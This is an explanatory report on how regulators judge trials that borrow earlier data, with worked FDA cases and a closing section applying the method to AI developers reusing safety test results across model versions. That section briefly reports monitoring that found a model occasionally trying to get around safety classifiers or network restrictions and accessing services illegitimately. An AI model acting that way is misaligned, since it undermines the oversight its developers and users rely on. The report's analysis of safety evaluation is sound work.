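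A reviewer should start with the top row, which shows how many more useless drugs would pass with borrowing. The bottom row shows what the sponsor hopes to gain from it. The middle rows matter when a small effect would not justify the drug's risks. For example, the fixed prior passes a drug with an effect of 0.1 more than half the time, even if that effect is too small to be worthwhile.

The second table shows how accurate the estimates are. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, which puts it on the same scale as the effect. Without borrowing, the bias is zero, the typical error is 0.100 and coverage is 95% in every row.

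| True effect | Bias, fixed prior | Typical error, fixed prior | Coverage, fixed prior | Bias, mixture | Typical error, mixture | Coverage, mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.120 | 82% | 0.05 | 0.114 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.094 | 92% | 0.04 | 0.098 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.075 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.081 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.067 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.074 | 98% |

The fixed prior supplies a third of the total information, so it pulls the estimate a third of the way from the true effect towards 0.3. If the drug has no effect, the bias is 0.10, and doctors who read the published result would see a benefit a third as large as the sponsor hoped for.

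Borrowing also makes the estimate less variable, which can outweigh the bias. The fixed prior gives a smaller typical error than the ordinary analysis when the true effect is between about 0.08 and 0.52. A sponsor could therefore truthfully report that borrowing improves accuracy over most of the plausible range. But the improvement disappears when the drug has no effect, which is when an accurate estimate would do most to protect patients.

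When the true effect is zero, coverage repeats the information in the first table. The trial succeeds exactly when the interval lies entirely above zero, so the 18% of intervals that exclude the true effect are the false approvals.

### Testing the design under priors other than its own

Each result in the tables above assumes a single value for the true effect, but a sponsor can also draw the effect from a design prior. The sponsor must prespecify a single analysis prior, but it can simulate the trial under as many design priors as it wants.

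If the sponsor also uses the analysis prior as the design prior, the design will look good whether or not the prior is right. The simulation then draws the true effects from the same distribution that the analysis assumes, so the posterior probabilities are correct in the simulation. Among simulated trials that give a 98% probability of benefit, the drug works in 98%. This would hold for any prior, even an absurdly optimistic one.

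The table shows the fixed prior tested under itself, then under a sceptical design prior with the same spread but centred on zero.

| Measure | True effects drawn from the analysis prior | True effects drawn from the sceptical prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials that succeed | 89% | 30% |
| Successful trials in which the drug is useless or harmful | 0.2% | 9% |
| Average bias | 0 | 0.10 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 95% | 77% |

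Under the sceptical prior, about 2% of the drugs that pass the ordinary test would be useless or harmful, compared with 9% of those that pass with the design that borrows.

FDA expects a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. Its example is a prior centred on the smallest clinically important effect, and it notes that a sponsor studying only effective treatments might use a single positive value. A single positive value is suitable for calculating power but can't be used to assess false approvals.

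In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, Kert Viele, a statistician at Berry Consultants, a firm that designs Bayesian trials, explains that design priors are used to show how a trial behaves for someone whose prior differs from the sponsor's. He would leave out beliefs that nobody could hold, such as that a drug makes patients immortal. He also sees value in checking how a trial performs at individual true effects, even when the final judgment will rest on an average, because some rules matter most in a narrow range of effects. For example, a rule for stopping a failing trial early is most useful when the true effect is near zero.

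The design prior can also determine how many patients a trial needs. Murasaki and colleagues studied sample sizes set using Psioda and Ibrahim's average error rate, which covers only the part of the prior at or below zero effect. When the earlier trial was very successful, nearly all of that part lay right at zero, so the average came close to the ordinary type I error rate and the method needed at least as many patients as a trial without borrowing. Their alternative design prior reduced the number of patients but let the ordinary type I error rate rise above the nominal level. A reviewer who sees a small trial with a well-controlled average error rate should therefore ask for the error rate at exactly zero effect.

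### When the sponsor borrows a control group

If the sponsor borrows only control patients, the type I error rate depends on how the new control patients compare with the old ones, which nobody knows before the trial. Statisticians call this difference "drift". It can come from better care, different hospitals or different patients. The error rate rises when the new control patients do better than the old ones, as in the Crohn's disease example. When they do worse, the trial is more likely to miss an effective drug. Borrowing a randomised comparison avoids much of this, because a change that affects both groups equally tends to cancel out.

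*Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (Viele, Berry and colleagues, 2014) examines a trial with 200 patients on a new drug and 200 on a control treatment. In an earlier study, 65 of 100 control patients had responded. The paper compares six approaches: ignoring the old data, pooling them with the new controls, pooling only if a test found no difference, a power prior, a hierarchical model, and dropping the new control group. The old data stayed fixed while the true response rate of the new control patients varied. Pooling reduced the mean squared error when that rate was between about 58% and 73%.

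The next table gives approximate results for pooling in this trial, using an ordinary z-test instead of the paper's exact test. Power is for a drug that raises the response rate by 12 percentage points, the improvement Viele and colleagues used.

| True response rate of new controls | Type I error rate with pooling | Power with pooling | Power without borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.2% | 50% | 69% |
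| 65% | 1.8% | 84% | 76% |
| 75% | 10.5% | 99% | 87% |

In the middle row, borrowing both lowers the error rate and raises power, which is what makes borrowed controls attractive. But the sponsor can't choose which row applies. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* shows that with a fixed prior, the error rate can approach 100% as outcomes in the new controls improve, whatever constant threshold the sponsor picks.

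Dropping the new control group is the most extreme form of borrowing, because the analysis then treats the control response rate as known to be 65%. To pass, the drug would need at least 144 of 200 patients to respond. If the control response rate today were actually 70%, a drug no better than the control treatment would pass about 29% of the time.

Viele and colleagues accept that enough drift will ruin any borrowing, but they argue that the old data also show how likely drift is. If several large trials all found response rates near 65%, a true rate of 90% in the next one is hard to believe. Their own example has only one earlier study, of 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 74%. A true rate near 75% is therefore plausible even if nothing has changed since. Viele and Saunders, in *when should you borrow historical data or real world evidence*, treat assessing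 drift as part of deciding whether to borrow at all.

*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) shows how much harm a modest trend in control response rates can do. The simulated trial had 60 patients and could borrow from eight earlier control groups of 30 patients each. About 20% of control patients responded, and the drug raised this to about 40%. The analysis used a robust mixture prior with 10% of the weight on a vague component. In one set of simulations, response rates in the old and new control groups varied randomly around the same average. In another, the response rate had risen over time, from about 14% in the oldest group to nearly 20% in the most recent. Each scenario had 10,000 simulations.

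| Borrowed control groups | Type I error rate | Power | Bias, percentage points | Typical error, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% | 39% | −1.2 | 11.1 |
| All eight, no trend | 2.6% | 53% | 0.4 | 10.3 |
| All eight, with the trend | 4.0% | 58% | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| The seven with the lowest response rates, with the trend | 5.3% | 62% | 2.6 | 10.7 |

Without a trend, the error rate of 2.6% is within simulation error of 2.5%, and the gain in power is large. With the trend, both the error rate and power rise, because the older control groups make the drug look better whether it works or not. The mean squared error is still smaller than without borrowing, so reporting only power and mean squared error would not reveal the increased error rate. Dropping the control group with the best results raises the error rate further.

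These error rates are also averages over different sets of historical data, because Chiam and colleagues generated new historical data in every run. That is a good way to judge a method, but a sponsor planning a real trial already has its historical data, so a reviewer also needs the error rate with those data held fixed.

Chiam and colleagues simulated a trial of secukinumab in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The trial had 30 patients, with four on the drug for each one on placebo, and could borrow data from eight earlier placebo groups. If placebo patients responded at the expected rate of 25%, borrowing from all eight groups kept the type I error rate below 2.5%, but borrowing only from the groups that made success most likely raised it above 2.5%. The chance of success, averaged over the prior, was 19% without borrowing, 44% with all eight groups and 62%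 with the single most favorable group, so a reviewer who compared only these averages would prefer the most biased design.

Adjusting for patients' characteristics can reduce drift if differences in age or severity explain it. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* compares methods that do this. Adjustment can't correct for unmeasured differences, so the simulations should include some drift that remains after adjustment.

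### What the report must contain

FDA asks for a comprehensive simulation report whenever a sponsor needs simulations to estimate how a design performs. The draft doesn't set a minimum number of simulated trials. Its requirements are spread over several sections and amount to the following:

- the simulation code, and a detailed description of the simulation's design, implementation and results;
- scenarios that are prespecified, comprehensive and plausible, and that cover nuisance values as well as treatment effects;
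- for a borrowed treatment effect, scenarios with plausible degrees of conflict between the prior and the new data, including no effect in the target population;
- the chances of success and the accuracy of the estimates, including bias, mean squared error and the width or coverage of intervals;
- comparisons with other designs, including simpler ones, when the proposed design is complex;
- for analyses that approximate the posterior by random sampling, the settings, the checks that the sampling worked, and a plan for when it doesn't.

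The last item affects the simulation results as well as the final analysis. If the sampling fails in some of the 10,000 trials and the sponsor leaves those out, the reported error rate describes only the trials that were easy to analyse. The report should state how many runs failed and how the sponsor counted them.

Simulation reports probably mislead most often by covering too narrow a range of scenarios. In the pooling example, a report that covered control response rates from 60% to 70% would show a maximum type I error rate of about 4.5% and omit the 10.5% rate at 75%. With dynamic discounting, a report can also mislead if its scenarios are too far apart. The mixture's type I error rate peaks when the informative prior is moderately optimistic, so a sponsor that simulated only perfect agreement and extreme conflict would miss the worst case.

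Some reports may omit the scenario where the true effect is zero. If the performance table began at a true effect of 0.1, the fixed prior would appear only to raise power.

The average type I error rate can look acceptable even when the simulations cover a wide enough range of scenarios and the rate is high in one of them. Suppose the sponsor assigns an 80% probability to a 65% response rate among new controls, and 10% each to rates of 55% and 75%. The average type I error rate with pooling is then 2.5%, which looks like perfect control. The reviewer should ask for the rate in each scenario and the weights used to calculate the average.

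Without the code, a reviewer has to trust that the sponsor simulated the design described in the protocol. If the protocol specifies a prior worth 50 patients but the program uses 25, the report will show a type I error rate of 7.5% instead of 18.4%, and nothing in the tables will look wrong. A reviewer who has the code can find the mistake and run scenarios the sponsor left out.

A report should also compare the design with something simpler, such as an ordinary test with the same number of patients. The comparison is fair only if both have the same type I error rate, and Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that in many simple trials the design then has no advantage in power. Sometimes the advantage is small even before the error rates are matched. When Chiam and colleagues increased the new trial to 250 patients per group and made the drug's effect smaller, borrowing all eight control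 groups raised power only from 39% to 43%. For that gain, a sponsor would have to justify a complicated prior and the risk of drift.

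## Judging a finished analysis that borrowed earlier data

A finished trial gives one result instead of thousands of simulated ones, and a reviewer has to work out how much of it comes from the new patients and how much from the prior. The reviewer can mostly settle this with four checks, done in order: whether the sponsor followed its plan, whether the new data conflict with the prior, what the new data show alone, and how much borrowing is needed to reach the trial's conclusion.

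Suppose the 100-patient trial ends with an average improvement of 0.14. The protocol specified a prior centred on 0.3 and equivalent to 50 patients, and it required a probability of benefit above 97.5% for success. The combined estimate is (100 × 0.14 + 50 × 0.3) / 150 = 0.193, with a 95% credible interval from 0.03 to 0.35. The probability of benefit is 99.1%, so the trial succeeds.

### Comparing the analysis with the plan

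The reviewer first compares the final analysis with the dated protocol. If the protocol had specified a prior worth 25 patients, the same results would give a probability of 97.3% and the trial would fail. A sponsor that doubled that prior to 50 patients without disclosing the change would make the trial pass on the same patient data.

Between the design stage and the final analysis, a sponsor may correct errors in the earlier dataset or change which patients it includes. Each change may be an improvement, but the reviewer should see the result with and without it.

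### Checking for conflict between the prior and the data

FDA takes its definition of prior-data conflict from the statisticians Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov. Conflict occurs when the observed data would be surprising under most of the effects that are plausible under the prior. For normal data, if the prior is right, the new average should fall around 0.3 with a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/100), or 0.173. The observed average of 0.14 is (0.3 − 0.14) / 0.173 = 0.92 standard deviations below 0.3. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 36% of the time, so the check shows no sign of conflict.

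This is weak reassurance. With the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations, the new patients' average must fall below −0.04 to raise an alarm on the low side, which happens only 35% of the time if the drug does nothing. The trial succeeds at any average above 0.09, so it fails anyway at every result low enough to raise an alarm. This design passes 18.4% of useless drugs, and practically none of those passes raise an alarm.

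A stronger prior changes this a little. With a prior worth 100 patients, an average between about −0.02 and 0.02 counts as a success but also triggers an alarm.

As with dynamic discounting, the main problem is the small size of the trial. With 400 new patients, the check would catch 55% of useless drugs, and adding more patients would help only gradually because the prior itself is uncertain. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation would make the check more sensitive, but it would flag about 32% of trials in which the prior is right and still miss the result of 0.14.

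An interval for the gap between the earlier and new averages is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. Here the earlier average exceeds the new one by 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.50. The data are compatible with no gap, and also with a gap of 0.3, the size expected if the drug had no effect in the new patients.

### Reading the new data alone

Without borrowing, the z-score is 1.4, the probability of benefit is 91.9%, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.34. The new trial fails.

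Borrowing can still be legitimate when the new data don't pass on their own, since a sponsor that planned to borrow may have enrolled fewer patients for that reason. But approval would then depend on the earlier evidence, so the reviewer has to be satisfied with how the sponsor chose it. If the new data had passed on their own, a dispute about the prior could still change the estimated benefit but not the verdict. In this example borrowing raises the estimate from 0.14 to 0.19, and doctors should be able to see both numbers.

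### Finding the tipping point

A tipping-point analysis varies an assumption until the verdict changes. For the amount of borrowing, the reviewer solves

(100 × 0.14 + 0.3 × n0) / √(100 + n0) = 1.96,

which gives n0 of about 27. If the 0.3 came from an earlier study of 100 patients, the trial succeeds at any weight above 27%, and the sponsor used 50%.

| Prior | Estimated effect | Probability of benefit | Verdict at 97.5% |
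| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.140 | 91.9% | Fails |
| Sceptical, centred on 0, worth 25 patients | 0.112 | 89.5% | Fails |
| Centred on 0.3, worth 10 patients | 0.155 | 94.7% | Fails |
| Centred on 0.3, worth 25 patients | 0.172 | 97.3% | Fails |
| Half-and-half mixture with a vague prior | 0.182 | 97.6% | Succeeds |
| Centred on 0.3, worth 50 patients | 0.193 | 99.1% | Succeeds |
| Centred on 0.3, worth 100 patients | 0.220 | 99.9% | Succeeds |

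The mixture passes by a tenth of a percentage point, so a sponsor that had chosen a slightly different starting weight might have failed.

The reviewer can also vary the prior's mean. With the weight fixed at 50 patients, the trial succeeds as long as that mean is above 0.20. Anyone who thinks the earlier study overstated the effect by more than a third should therefore reject the finding of success.

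Reviewers can't determine from a tipping point how much borrowing is reasonable, so they can easily call 27 patients' worth modest if they like the drug or excessive if they dislike it. It would be safer for reviewers to record their maximum acceptable borrowing before they see the results, and then compare it with the tipping point.

### What FDA wants in the final report

FDA's 2026 draft lists what a sponsor should add to the usual clinical study report:

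- the main features of the design and analysis plan, including the prior and the reasons for it;
- the estimated effect, its uncertainty, the posterior distribution, and whether the trial met its success criteria;
- sensitivity analyses under other reasonable priors, including some with different degrees of borrowing;
- model checks, including an assessment of prior-data conflict and a comparison of the model's predictions with the observed data;
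- for analyses that approximate the posterior by random sampling, evidence that the sampling worked, and an explanation of any departure from the planned settings;
- the software, its version, documented code, and the random seeds needed to reproduce the results;
- a discussion of the overall conclusions and how far they depend on the assumptions.

When the discounting is dynamic, the draft also calls for recalculating the prior's effective sample size after the trial.

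The list covers all four checks in some form but leaves gaps a sponsor could exploit. It sets no cutoff for conflict and doesn't require a tipping point or an alternative prior with zero borrowing, though elsewhere the draft calls an analysis with a noninformative prior "often helpful". In the example, a sponsor could report success under priors worth 40, 50 and 60 patients and call the conclusion robust.

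### Rebyota

Rebyota is the best test of these checks because FDA has published so much about it and its numbers happen to be close to those of the 100-patient example. According to Adewuni and Gao (2022), *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety*, the sponsor, Rebiotix, first planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each. Recruitment was difficult, partly because patients could already get unapproved fecal transplants. FDA and the company agreed on a single trial that would borrow phase 2 data through a hierarchical model.

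The Rebyota analysis had two thresholds for the probability that the treatment beats placebo. A probability above 99.93% could substitute for two successful trials, and one above 97.5% would count as a single successful trial. The result was 99.1%, which met only the lower threshold.

The analysis departed from its plan in several ways. FDA's briefing document (2022) records that the company recalculated the thresholds at the end to match the actual number of patients, which lowered the looser one from 97.7% to 97.5%. The company had also left six patients out of the phase 2 data by mistake. During the review, FDA asked for a new analysis that applied the phase 3 trial's definitions of who counted as a patient to the phase 2 trial. The new analysis raised the probability from 98.6% to 99.1%. A change requested by a regulator is less suspicious than one requested by a sponsor. Both probabilities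 also fall between the two thresholds, whether original or recalculated, so none of the changes affected the verdict.

The table compares the trials. The probabilities in the first three rows are normal approximations calculated from FDA's counts, and the last row gives the official analysis.

| Data | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Difference | Probability of benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
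| Phase 3 alone | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 8.8 points | 92.1% |
| Phase 2 alone, one dose | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 19.9 points | 96.8% |
| Both, pooled at full weight | 69.9% | 56.3% | 13.7 points | 99.4% |
| Hierarchical model | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points | 99.1% |

Success means no recurrence of the infection within eight weeks. Neither trial reaches 97.5% alone. The phase 3 result has a z-score of 1.41, almost the same as in the example. After six months, the phase 3 patients on Rebyota were also ahead, by 9.1 points, and FDA reports a two-sided p-value of 0.156.

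The two estimated benefits, 8.8 and 19.9 points, are only 0.89 standard errors apart, so a check on the treatment effect does not show a conflict. But the placebo groups' success rates differ by 18 points, or 1.97 standard errors, which is right at the usual cutoff.

Borrowing lowered the estimated success rate by 0.6 percentage points with Rebyota and by 4.9 points with placebo, so the whole increase in the estimated benefit, from 8.8 to 13.1 points, comes from earlier placebo patients who did badly. Those patients may have been harder to treat, because the phase 2 trial generally required at least two recurrences before enrollment and the phase 3 trial required only one.

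FDA considered the trials similar enough to borrow from because they tested the same product at the same dose in broadly similar patients. The trials weren't identical, so it chose a model with dynamic borrowing. But the model's placebo estimate was still about 80% of the way from the phase 3 estimate to the fully pooled one. As in the 100-patient example, a dynamic method borrowed heavily when the conflict was too uncertain to detect clearly.

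If the phase 2 patients count at a fixed weight, the probability of benefit passes 97.5% at a weight of about 43%. That calculation pools each treatment group separately, which favors Rebyota because the phase 2 data enlarge the placebo group by half but the treated group by only a fifth. Combining the two randomised differences instead would require a weight of about 72%. At full weight, this second method gives a benefit of 11.6 points and a probability of 98.4%.

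The conclusion at the looser threshold therefore holds under either method, but only with substantial borrowing. No borrowing weight, up to and including full pooling, would have reached 99.93%.

The looser threshold was also less strict than it may have seemed. Adewuni (2022), in *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum*, describes it as equivalent to a type I error rate below 2.5%, but Adewuni and Gao add in their slides that this holds without borrowing. If the phase 2 data counted in full and 65% of patients in both phase 3 groups avoided recurrence, a useless product would pass about 20% of the time. The actual model discounted conflicting data, so its error rate was probably lower, but there is no reason to think it was as low as 2.5%.

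Before the company ran the analysis, FDA had concluded that meeting the stricter of two thresholds would be enough to show effectiveness. When the result met only the looser one, the agency looked for other support. Wang (2022), in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, gives four considerations: the disease is serious, other treatments are limited, placebo-controlled trials are hard to enroll, and Rebyota's success rate resembled the rates in its open-label studies and in trials of similar products.

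Three of these are reasons to accept weaker evidence. Only the similarity of success rates is evidence that the product works, and it isn't strong. Success ranged from 50% to 79% in the open-label studies, but 62% of phase 3 patients avoided recurrence on placebo. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the open-label patients would have recovered anyway.

FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data supported effectiveness. Some doubted that the result was statistically robust, given the number of patients, while others found it persuasive enough for patients with few options. Adewuni and Gao also showed the committee that the probability falls as the required benefit rises, from 97.8% for a benefit above 2 points to 93.0% above 5 and 71.5% above 10. If the protocol had required a 97.5% probability of at least a 5-point benefit, the trial would have failed.

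FDA, which approved Rebyota in November 2022, worked from a Bayesian analysis of its efficacy. Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Rebyota* also describes a Bayesian evaluation of efficacy.

### Two diabetes drugs in children

Borrowing had a smaller role in the applications for empagliflozin and linagliptin, because the Bayesian analyses were only supportive. The sponsor built models from its earlier studies to predict the children's responses from their baseline characteristics. FDA's draft doesn't state how much weight the adult data received or what the supportive analyses found.

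A single trial, DINAMO, compared empagliflozin and linagliptin with placebo in 157 patients aged 10 to 17. After 26 weeks, empagliflozin had lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.84 percentage points more than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.50. For linagliptin the difference was 0.34 points, and the interval ran from a 0.30-point worsening to a 0.99-point improvement.

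The tipping point for empagliflozin is zero because the children's data alone gave a probability of benefit of about 99.4%, so adult data could only add support. FDA approved the drug for children aged 10 and over in 2023.

For linagliptin, the children's data alone give a probability of benefit of about 85%. If the adult trials pointed to a benefit of 0.6 points, a prior with that mean would have needed about nine-tenths as much information as the children's trial to raise the probability to 97.5%. Adult trials of a diabetes drug enroll far more patients than this one did, so a sponsor could have discounted them severely and still borrowed that much information.

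FDA did not approve linagliptin for children, and the drug's US label says that the trial did not demonstrate effectiveness in them. FDA reviewers had accepted the case for borrowing adult data for both drugs, but that did not make the adult data decisive. Both outcomes match what the children's results would have implied without borrowing.

### A vaccine trial in which the prior hardly mattered

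Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of their COVID-19 vaccine was also Bayesian, but its prior contained almost no information. The prior was centred on about 41% of cases occurring in the vaccinated group, the share expected if the vaccine had 30% efficacy and the two groups were the same size. It carried the weight of 1.7 cases, as if the companies had already seen 0.7 of a case among vaccinated people and one among those on placebo.

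At the final analysis, the companies needed a probability above 98.6% (c in FDA's notation) that efficacy exceeded 30% (a). The 98.6% threshold was stricter than the usual 97.5% because the trial included several earlier looks at the data.

The final count was 8 cases among vaccinated people and 162 among those on placebo, for an efficacy of about 95% and a posterior probability above 99.99%. The vaccine would still have passed if about 55 of the 170 cases had been in the vaccinated group. A sceptical prior centred on 30% efficacy would overturn the result only if it carried as much weight as roughly 3,000 cases, many times more than the trial observed.

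People could accept this result without agreeing with the companies about the prior, so it is a good precedent for using Bayesian calculations in a large trial but a poor one for borrowing earlier data.

### How far these cases generalize

FDA's approval of Rebyota shows that the agency will accept borrowed data as the main evidence of effectiveness, at least for a serious disease with few treatments. FDA had set a demanding threshold for success, and the result missed it, but the agency approved the product on a broader judgment. This is consistent with FDA's description of success criteria as a point of discussion, but it also means that a threshold agreed in advance limits the agency less than it limits the sponsor. The linagliptin application shows that reviewers can accept an argument for borrowing and still decline to approve a drug when the new patients' results are weak.

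There is little other evidence. FDA selected the examples in its draft, and several are only proposals. Rebyota is the only one in which borrowing in the primary analysis supported an approval. A sponsor can't infer from that approval that a probability of 99.1% would be enough for a milder disease, or that FDA would accept a similar gap between control groups again.

We also can't tell from the cases how often borrowing leads to false approvals. We would need a list of every product approved this way and later trials large enough to show which ones work. Even if FDA approved 20 products with borrowed evidence and later trials confirmed all of them, the true share of false approvals could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

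## Working out the risk when AI developers reuse safety evidence from earlier models

AI developers replace their models so often that they nearly always have test results from a similar model when a new version is ready. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Running every safety test on every version would be slow and expensive, especially the tests that need human participants, so it is reasonable to give earlier results some weight.

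In most published examples, developers justify reusing safety evidence by argument. They compare the new model with an earlier one, conclude that little has changed, and apply the earlier verdict to the new model. If they used an informative prior instead, they would have to state how much weight the old results get, and anyone could then calculate how much that weight raises the chance that an unsafe model passes.

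### How Anthropic relies on its earlier models

Developers publish their test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains how the company applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for catastrophic risks. For models that don't push the capability frontier, Anthropic "may omit some high-effort forms of investigation like uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It skipped uplift trials and expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behavior) when assessing whether Opus 5 could help make chemical or biological weapons. It did so because Opus 5 did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described in June as the most capable model it had ever trained.

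The evidence for that comparison was mixed. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, partly because of an experiment in which each model had 24 hours to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic saw the same problem in other tasks, but three runs are weak evidence that the expensive tests are unnecessary.

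Anthropic also carries over its rating of alignment risk, the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. It kept the rating for Opus 5 at "very low" because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards) and showed no new concerning properties. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 carried over a rating of "low" from the company's August risk report. When several models share a rating, a mistake in the original assessment affects all of them.

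A model can also be riskier than the one it replaces even when its developer has more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, although Opus and Mythos models were more capable than Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models together, comes closest to stating an informative prior. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. However, "unlikely" doesn't give readers a number to combine with new test results.

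The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's step-by-step risk judgments as "a function of vibes". He thinks most of them turn out well, but he doubts the method would catch a small improvement that makes a model dangerous. That is a fair criticism of informal comparison, because each new model may be only slightly riskier than the last. Anthropic's cards don't show how heavily OpenAI or Google rely on their own earlier models.

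### What the EU's code allows

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives this kind of comparison a formal role. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns what the European Commission calls a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The new model has to meet three conditions:

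- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

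The developer of a model with this status doesn't have to get an independent outside evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model has the status for every risk the developer identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months. The developer must justify the status to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

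The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment, but a model already on the market before the chapter was published can qualify without it. The criteria do not expressly stop a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one, so a developer could build a chain of models, each with a negligible increase in risk over the one before.

The status works much like pooling data after a test for difference, the clinical method that switches abruptly between full borrowing and none. A small benchmark can miss a real difference because it is too imprecise. Suppose two models answer separate sets of 200 questions, the old model gets 50% right, and the new one would get 55% right in the long run. The standard error of the gap is about 5 percentage points, so an ordinary significance test would miss the increase about 83% of the time.

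Anthropic's own capability index has the same problem. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which Anthropic called statistically indistinguishable. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true difference could range from about 5 points in Mythos 5's favor to 7 points in Opus 5's. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130, so 7 points is more than five months of progress at the average pace since then.

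The code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error. A developer could provide one by showing that any increase is smaller than a stated amount, rather than just reporting that it found no increase. If the two models are equal, the developer would need about 1,240 questions per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase with 95% confidence. It would need fewer if both models answered the same questions and tended to get the same ones wrong.

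### How much extra risk a stated weight adds

A safety test should start from the assumption that the model is unsafe, just as a drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing. The error to control is false clearance, which means passing a model whose true failure rate is above the stated limit.

Suppose a developer must show with 95% posterior probability that a model fails less than 1 time in 1,000. A failure could be giving usable instructions for a weapon. The developer starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and allows no failures in the test.

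After n clean runs, the posterior probability that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher is 0.999 raised to the power n + 1. This first drops below 5% at n = 2,994. If an earlier version had 2,000 clean runs and each counts with weight w, the exponent becomes n + 2,000w + 1, so each old run replaces w new ones. At half weight, the developer needs 1,000 fewer new runs.

A model that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 just misses the standard. Its probability of passing n runs without a failure is 0.999^n. Any worse model passes less often, so this is the highest possible rate of false clearance.

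| Weight on the earlier version's 2,000 clean runs | Clean runs the new model needs | Chance of passing if it fails 1 time in 1,000 | Chance of passing if it fails 1 time in 10,000 | Failure rate the new runs alone could rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,994 | 5.0% | 74.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 1,994 | 13.6% | 81.9% | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Full | 994 | 37.0% | 90.5% | 3 in 1,000 |

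Full borrowing cuts the number of new runs by two-thirds. It raises the chance of passing a good model by 16 percentage points, but raises the chance of false clearance by 32. As in the simple clinical trials, the developer could make the same decisions by ignoring the old runs and running a shorter test. Under full borrowing, the new data alone support a limit of only 3 in 1,000.

If the earlier version had 2,994 clean runs of its own, giving them full weight would clear the new model without any new tests, as happens when a developer simply carries over the earlier verdict. At half weight, the new model would need 1,497 clean runs of its own. If every later version also borrows half of the total evidence behind the previous one, each still needs 1,497 new clean runs, and a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 passes 22% of the time.

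Dynamic discounting doesn't help much here because, under a rule that allows no failures, every new model that passes has a clean record that matches the earlier one. In the example, a mixture prior with half its weight on the full earlier record and half on the uniform prior requires 1,003 clean runs instead of 994.

AI developers can collect more new data instead of borrowing, which drug companies can rarely do, because automated tests are cheap to repeat. A developer could decide in advance to run 4,741 tests and allow one failure. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 would then pass 92% of the time, slightly more often than with full borrowing, and the chance of false clearance would stay at 5%. Much borrowing is therefore hard to justify for automated tests. It is easier to justify for uplift trials and expert red-teaming, but those have so few participants that the prior could easily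 outweigh the new data.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is only an example, and many harms would need a lower limit. A model used a million times could fail 999 times and still meet the 1 in 1,000 limit. Developers can measure much lower rates while a model is in use, at least for behavior they can detect. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses it checked.

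### What a number adds to the argument

If a developer says only that a new model resembles an old one, a reviewer can't tell how many failures would have changed the developer's mind. When the developer reports that it counted 2,000 old runs at half weight, the reviewer can recalculate the result at quarter weight or zero. For a new model with 1,500 runs and no failures, the conclusion changes at a weight of about 75%.

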